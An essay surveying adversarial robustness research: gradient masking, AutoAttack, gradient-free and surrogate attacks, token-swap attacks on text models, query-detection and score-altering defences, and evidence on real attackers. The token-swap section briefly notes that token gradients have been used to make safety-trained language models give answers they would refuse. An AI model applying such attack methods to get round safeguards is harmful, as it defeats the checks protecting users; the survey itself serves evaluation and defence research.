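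Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time, partly by using a gradient-free attack called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). SPSA estimates the gradient much as NES does, from opposite pairs of random perturbations, but each perturbation moves every value up or down at random by the same amount. The table shows the accuracy that remained under an earlier type of test and under their attack.

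| Defence | Earlier test | New attack | How the new attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Random resizing, ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Gradients over random choices |
| Denoising network, ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole model |

Only two of these four results needed a gradient-free attack. The denoising network was fully differentiable, and the earlier test had attacked the classifier without it. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up the image, was a harder case because gradients vanish as they pass back through the long clean-up process. Athalye and colleagues still reduced its accuracy to 9% with a differentiable stand-in. SPSA therefore showed that the defence was weak without anyone having to repair its gradients. However, it was not a stronger attack, and Uesato and colleagues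 found that it needed a lot of computation.

The JPEG result also corrects a claim by Alzantot and colleagues, who wrote that many gradient-estimating attacks cannot be directly applied to non-differentiable defences. SPSA estimates gradients, but it worked against JPEG because it measures the loss over a finite distance.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein used these lessons to build a standard test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a success if any of them works. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of the new loss. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth is Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with 5,000 queries.

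AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The next table shows the accuracy remaining under attack for four CIFAR-10 networks, identified by their designers or method.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | New loss | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
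| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

In the first two rows, Square Attack exposed a failure that the cross-entropy attack had missed, and the repaired gradient attack then did better still. This was the usual pattern. Square Attack beat the cross-entropy attack on seven of the 37 non-MNIST models in the main results. The gradient attack with the new loss beat Square Attack on six of those seven, though it also took nine times as many steps because it tried nine target classes. The exception was the k-winners-take-all network, where a better loss doesn't remove the jumps but Square Attack makes changes large enough to cross many of them.

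Randomness in a defence can also hinder gradient-free attacks. On one randomised CIFAR-10 defence, a cross-entropy attack with averaged gradients left 48.8% accuracy, while Square Attack left 78.6%, even though it averaged 20 forward passes for each decision. A search that keeps or rejects small changes can easily keep one that only seemed to help because of noise.

A fixed set of attacks also has limits. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, although nearly all the designers had tried to test their defence with attacks adapted to it. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive tests cannot be automated. Croce and Hein recommend their own AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

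### Checks in current use

Gradient masking is less likely if a gradient-free attack does slightly worse than PGD and ends at similar losses. Uesato and colleagues found this for an adversarially trained network, whose accuracy was 51% under the gradient-free attack SPSA and 47% under PGD. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), accuracy was 64.9% under a larger SPSA test and 61.1% under PGD.

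Researchers still run such checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes a section on them for its new defence. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, replaced one compressor's gradient with random noise. The attack performed about as well as before, so the real gradient had contributed almost nothing.

Some checks of a gradient's accuracy are weaker than they look. *DRIFT* (2025) tests an ImageNet defence by comparing the slope from backpropagation with finite differences along random directions, and reports mismatches of about 0.001 to 0.01. The gradient's median length was 1.67, so on an image with 150,528 values, the slope along a random direction would typically be only 0.004. If the mismatches are absolute differences, they are about as large as the slopes. The longest finite-difference step had length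 0.01, which changes a typical pixel value by less than a hundredth of a grey level. A surface could therefore pass this check and still be jagged over the distances an attack covers.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, object to testing an isolated model against an attacker with unlimited access, because this ignores the rest of the system, where slowing an attacker down may give the owner time to react. Athalye and colleagues had taken the opposite view, that a defence is no more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Delay can be valuable in a monitored system, but gradient masking is an unreliable way to get it, because an attacker who can only send queries never had access to the gradient, and one who has the weights can often repair it.

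### Do many solutions call for a global search?

Even an accurate gradient can lead PGD to a local maximum. Zarzecki and Arabas took the varied endpoints of their repeated local searches as evidence that attacks call for global optimisation. But their search, which raises random pixel values until the label changes and then shrinks each change, can stop at a point that isn't an optimum. Suppose an image has two values, and the label changes when the increases $a$ and $b$ satisfy $2a + b \ge 1$. The only optimum is the shortest successful perturbation, $(0.4, 0.2)$, but the search can stop at many other points. A run that raises only the first value ends at $(0.5, 0)$, and one that raises only the second ends at $(0, 1)$. The search can't shrink either perturbation further because it adjusts one value at a time. An attacker could reach the optimum from either endpoint by moving along the decision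 boundary, getting steadily closer to the original image.

The experiment therefore shows that many different perturbations fool the model, as we'd expect when the misclassified inputs fill a whole region. It doesn't show that local methods get trapped at poor solutions. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD and found many local maxima in real networks, but an attacker needs a global search only if most of those maxima are too low to change the label.

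The gradient seems to be a poor guide only rarely for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This isn't proof, because both attacks could have missed the same isolated maximum. Still, Roith and colleagues found that consensus-based optimisation, designed for losses with many optima, had no general advantage on their hardest attacks.

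The cause is less clear on MNIST. Square Attack reduced accuracy further than any of AutoAttack's gradient attacks on eight of nine MNIST models and tied on the ninth. On those eight, it beat the attack with the new loss by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a pixel can move by almost a third of its range, so the loss may curve over that distance and PGD may stop too early. Some of these models may also mask their gradients, and the results don't separate the two causes.

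Even if local maxima are responsible, the remedy need not be a global optimiser. Square Attack is a local search that proposes large changes, and Auto-PGD also begins with large steps, of size $2\varepsilon$. Across 43 models, Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more than the best fixed-step version of PGD, depending on the loss. By comparison, masking in the worst cases hid failures on more than half of the images.

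### Swapping tokens

Text causes a different problem, because an attacker can't change a word by 3%. A language model reads text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or characters. We can write each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Replacing token $a$ at position $t$ with token $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The linear approximation therefore predicts a change in loss of

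$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t,b}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t,a}} .$$

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced this estimate for attacks on text classifiers that read one character at a time. One forward and one backward pass give a prediction for every possible swap. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that computing the exact values would take a separate forward pass for each swap. A text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about five million single swaps.

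Using the gradient to predict the effect of a token swap requires a long extrapolation. In an image attack, each value may move by only a few per cent of its range, and PGD can recompute the gradient along the way. A token swap covers the whole distance between two embeddings at once, and the points in between don't correspond to any text. Suppose the loss changes by $2s - 3s^2$ after a fraction $s$ of the swap. Extrapolating from the initial slope gives a rise of 2, but the completed swap lowers the loss by 1.

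The ranking may also favour swaps for which the linear prediction is unreliable. Most language models turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the predicted change is the gradient with respect to the embedding multiplied by the difference between the old and new embeddings. For a given direction, a more distant embedding therefore gets a higher score, but the error from curvature grows with the square of the distance.

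Attackers therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist and then run the model on each candidate. This can work even if the ranking is inaccurate. Suppose one swap in a thousand is good enough. A random shortlist of 100 would contain a good one about 10% of the time. If the gradient raised the share of good swaps on the list to 3%, the chance would be 95%, using 100 forward passes instead of five million.

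An attack usually needs several swaps, and the best pair may not include the best single swap. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes HotFlip's use of beam search to address this, keeping the $K$ most damaging sequences of swaps at each stage. With $r$ stages, the number of forward and backward passes grows as $Kr$. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) notes that HotFlip produced few successful examples when strict constraints allowed only one or two changes. A better gradient would not remove that limit, since there may be few successful swaps to find. Researchers have also used token gradients to get some safety-trained language models to give answers they would normally refuse.

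## When does an attacker have to work without gradients?

Repairing a masked gradient usually requires the model's weights, which many attackers don't have. Others have the weights but still can't backpropagate from the output to what they control. The methods that still work depend on which obstacle the attacker faces.

| Obstacle | Examples | What the attacker can still use | Helpful prior |
|---|---|---|---|
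| The owner hides the gradient | Hosted models | Gradient estimation, search, transfer | A surrogate's gradient, similarity of nearby pixels |
| The model has no useful gradient | Tree ensembles, fixed rules, yes/no features | Mainly search | Which changes are possible, where the thresholds lie |
| The gradient stops outside the model | Cameras, file parsers, compiled devices | Queries to the whole system, or gradients through an approximation of the missing part | Knowledge of how that part behaves |

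A hosted image classifier is usually an ordinary differentiable network, so estimators and searches both work on it. The number of queries an attacker can make ranges from unlimited to none. In an example from Suya and colleagues, an encrypted model runs on the attacker's own machine in a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor. The attacker can query it without limit but can't read the weights. A malware author, however, may have no way to test a file against the victim's classifier, which leaves only transfer attacks or blind guesses.

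A tree ensemble compares input features with thresholds and adds up the results. Its output is constant between thresholds, so even an attacker who has the whole model gets a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend search for such models. For numerical features, comparing outputs at points far enough apart can still reveal a trend, so their description of gradient estimation as "illogical" is too strong. But a yes/no feature has no intermediate values, so the attacker has to try changing it. An attacker who has the trees can shorten the search by reading off the thresholds. For example, 20 thresholds divide a feature's values into 21 ranges, and moving the feature within a range doesn't change the output.

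A camera or file parser can block gradients from reaching the original input, even if the model behind it is public. The attacker can query the whole system or backpropagate through a differentiable approximation of the component, as attackers did with defences that preprocess images. A model compiled for a device may run only the forward pass, so even the device's owner may have to reconstruct the network before computing any gradients.

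### Gradients from a stand-in

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can sometimes still use gradients by training a copy of the model and attacking the copy. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers found that Proofpoint, an email security company, was including its spam model's scores in email headers. The researchers used these scores to train a copy, which they attacked with white-box methods. A team at Kaspersky did something similar to its own company's malware detector, using only the detector's yes/no answers.

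An attacker can also use a gradient to shortlist discrete changes to a file, as with token swaps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), testing more candidates helped only up to a point, because the attack had already used the gradient to find the important positions. The paper models an attacker without gradients as picking candidates at random.

How much a surrogate helps depends on the attacker's data. Suya and colleagues surveyed the literature up to 2023 and classified attackers by what a query returns, how much data they start with and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. A pretrained surrogate does not count as starting data, but the data it was trained on determine the degree of overlap with the target's training data. The table shows which combinations they found.

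| Overlap with the target's data | Amount of data | No queries | Label only | Top-$k$ scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little or none | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
| None | Ample | – | – | – | – |
| Partial | Little or none | Studied | – | – | Studied |
| Partial | Ample | – | – | – | – |
| Complete | Little or none | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |
| Complete | Ample | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |

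Half of the 24 combinations are empty, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that resembles the target's only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case. Someone attacking a medical image classifier, for example, could easily download ImageNet but not the hospital's scans.

The survey lists query attacks with pretrained surrogates only for attackers who see all the target's scores and whose surrogate was trained on data that closely match the target's. But at least one attack, the biased random walk by Brunner and colleagues, had already combined a surrogate's gradient with labels alone in 2019. Attacks missing from the survey's table may therefore be little studied rather than impossible.

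Attacks that use more information aren't always more effective. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that returns only the top label and its score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, it clearly beat the one existing attack for this setting. But SignFlip, which ignores the score, did better still at most query counts in that range.

### A system that returns only text

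In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR, which converts a picture of a page into text. They assumed that the attacker could submit an image and read the resulting text, but had no access to scores or weights and no fixed set of labels. Rounding, JPEG compression and splitting the page into tiles also interrupted the gradient. The model's weights are public, so they were simulating an attack on a hosted service.

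The attack needs a number to optimise, so Sun and colleagues measured how much the new text resembled the original. If $M$ is the total length of the matching passages in texts $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

$$\rho = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|} ,$$

which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. They estimated its gradient from four opposite pairs of random perturbations at each step. With one more query to check the result, 20 steps and one query for the original page, an attack took at most 181 queries.

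An attack counted as successful if $\rho$ fell to 0.05 or below. None of the attacks on the pilot's nine English pages succeeded with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. On Chinese pages, attempts to make the model output chosen text didn't change its output. On a separate demonstration page, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself, and $\rho$ fell to 0.057, just above the threshold.

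Sun and colleagues emphasise that the number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image. With the same number of queries, however, the estimate is less accurate for a larger image. A colour page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values. Even if all 80 measured slopes were exact and came from the same point, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient would typically be only 0.005. Getting a fifth of the possible $L_2$ gain would take about 126,000 slopes, or 252,000 queries in opposite pairs. The first update still moves almost every pixel by 0.03, nearly the whole budget, in a direction close to random.

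The pilot can't show whether the system is robust. It still lacked white-box and random-noise comparisons, so the failure on the demonstration page may have had little to do with the optimiser. Rounding and compression can also remove small perturbations before they reach the model.

### Making queries scarce or conspicuous

Attackers without gradients depend on queries, so a provider can defend a model without changing it, most simply by limiting the query rate. At 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 73 queries takes less than a day, one that needs 686 takes about a week, and one that needs 20,000 takes 200 days. The limit therefore delays label-only and small-perturbation attacks the most. It also restricts honest customers who need to process thousands of images.

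A provider can also withhold scores. An attacker may then need about nine times as many queries, as the earlier comparison of Square Attack with ADBA-md showed. But honest users also lose the scores, which they could use to judge when to distrust an answer.

Attack queries also tend to resemble one another, which makes them easier to detect. Eykholt and colleagues ran Square Attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Without a detector, every attack succeeded, after an average of 63 queries on an ordinary network and 72 on an adversarially trained one. They then tried three detectors, each of which compared every query with the previous 50. Depending on the detector, 17 to 34 attacks on the ordinary network succeeded before an alert, as did 8 to 24 on the adversarially trained one.

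They also monitored PGD, but an attacker who has the weights or uses a surrogate would normally run the model privately, where a detector can't see the queries. In a service with many customers, the detector would have to compare queries across accounts, and honest users may also send similar images, such as successive frames of a video. Eykholt and colleagues found that attackers who adapt can avoid alerts more often but need more queries and time.

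### Altering the scores

Two defences from 2026 keep the predicted label but falsify the scores. Random logit scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues published in July, multiplies all the logits by a new random number $m$ for each query. The ratio between any two class probabilities then becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left( \frac{p_i}{p_j} \right)^m .$$

Since $m$ is positive, the order of the classes stays the same. Suppose a two-class model gives an image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $m$ between 0.5 and 10, the reported probability for the top class can range from 0.55 to 0.98. An attacker whose perturbation lowers the true probability from 0.60 to 0.59 is unlikely to notice the change.

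An estimator magnifies these random differences because it divides them by a small distance. A random search, by contrast, keeps a poor candidate and its score when a small $m$ makes the candidate look good, then rejects real improvements that happen to get a larger $m$. With $m$ between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate on an ImageNet network fell from 100% to 49%. Its successes mostly came early, averaging 14 queries instead of 74. In this range, $m$ exceeds 100 about 90% of the time and most reported probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the service returns little more than a label.

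In gradient confusion, which Javeri and colleagues published in October, the server computes the model's gradient for each query and returns altered probabilities intended to make the attacker infer a different gradient. The alteration is deterministic, so repeating a query gives the same answer and the attacker has no noise to average out.

Javeri and colleagues compared both defences on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with $m$ between 0.5 and 10 and at most 1,000 queries per image. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

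| Attack | Use of scores | No defence | Random scaling | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, $L_\infty$ | Gradient estimation | 98% | 25% | 28% |
| Bandits, $L_2$ | Gradient estimation | 83% | 4% | 1% |
| SignHunter, $L_\infty$ | Flipping blocks of signs | 99% | 21% | 15% |
| Square Attack, $L_\infty$ | Random search | 99% | 47% | 31% |
| Square Attack, $L_2$ | Random search | 88% | 13% | 4% |

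Gradient confusion did better in four of the five rows, with its largest advantage against random search under $L_\infty$. But bandits may not represent estimators in general. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues on the same type of network, with 10,000 queries, random scaling reduced the success of bandits from 100% to 26% but that of NES only from 99% to 79%. NES averaged 30 samples per step, which probably cancelled some of the noise. Javeri and colleagues didn't test NES, so we don't know how well gradient confusion works against it. (The two papers share an author, and neither comparison is independent of the defences' designers.)

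The theory behind gradient confusion explains only part of its effect. For very small steps, Javeri and colleagues prove that a random search makes the wrong decision with a probability of at least $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores. At 50°, this is 28%. For attacks that estimate the gradient, their argument requires an angle above 90°, but the average angles on ten ImageNet images were between 24.5° and 84.4°. An attacker who follows a gradient that is off by 50° still gets 64% of the first-order $L_2$ gain. The rest of the protection perhaps comes from jumps in the altered scores over the larger distances that attacks cover.

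Neither defence makes the model itself more robust. Both leave the label unchanged, so they don't stop label-only or transfer attacks. Random scaling is also less effective against an attacker who repeats queries. When Dashtbani and colleagues averaged ten outputs per step, Square Attack's success rate rose from 40% to 55%, although the attack used up to ten times as many queries.

Gradient confusion has been tested less convincingly against adapted attacks. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the better of two adapted attacks succeeded on 30% of images against gradient confusion, 36% against random scaling, and 41% against AAA, an older defence that also reshapes the scores. But the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 34% against gradient confusion on the same network, so the adapted attacks were probably too weak to show the defence's limits. AAA did better against the ordinary attack,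 which succeeded on 27% of images.

Honest users keep the same accuracy but get less reliable scores. On CIFAR-10, random scaling raised the average calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.027 to 0.040. The same photograph can also get a different confidence each time it is submitted. On ImageNet, gradient confusion moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes, compared with 17 for random scaling, and increased computing time by about 15%. Either change could cause problems in a hospital that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor. A provider whose customers need only labels could withhold the scores instead of falsifying them.

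### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case involving gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these samples were unlike the training data. They examined a small subset more closely and found old tricks, which Eykholt and colleagues summarise as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

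Real attackers also face more than one model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, the first of which are meant to block large-scale activity such as repeated queries. Its output isn't immediate, so a spammer may not know which action triggered it. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts leave out an important part of the attacker's effort, the time spent working.

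Other reports support the same conclusion but add little independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, because outsiders have neither the weights nor query access and the input features constrain one another. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no known intruder has used gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some supposed real-world attacks without malice. Researchers were also behind the Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases. Eykholt and colleagues describe only one criminal case, a 2018 tax fraud in China that used deepfakes and a phone modified to bypass its camera, and they call it closer to brute force.

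Skilled attackers would probably not show up in this evidence. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, but a strong gradient attack could make the detector confident in a wrong answer. Victims may also not recognise or report such an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, although they cannot yet prove that any do. Their case is convincing for common attacks, at least up to 2022, but it doesn't prove that gradient attacks don't happen.

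People usually defend gradient tests by saying that a robustness test should measure what an attacker could do. Athalye and colleagues write that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. The model's owner has the weights, so they can easily run a gradient test, which can expose weaknesses that someone might later exploit using leaked weights or a surrogate model. We can accept this and still agree with Apruzzese and colleagues that a company should first spend money on the attacks it faces. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

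However, a gradient test looks for the worst case only within its perturbation budget, and it may not find it even there. Cropping a logo or misspelling a brand name can change a page far more than a budget of 8/255 allows. A phishing detector could therefore pass a strong PGD test and still fail against the tricks that Apruzzese and colleagues found.
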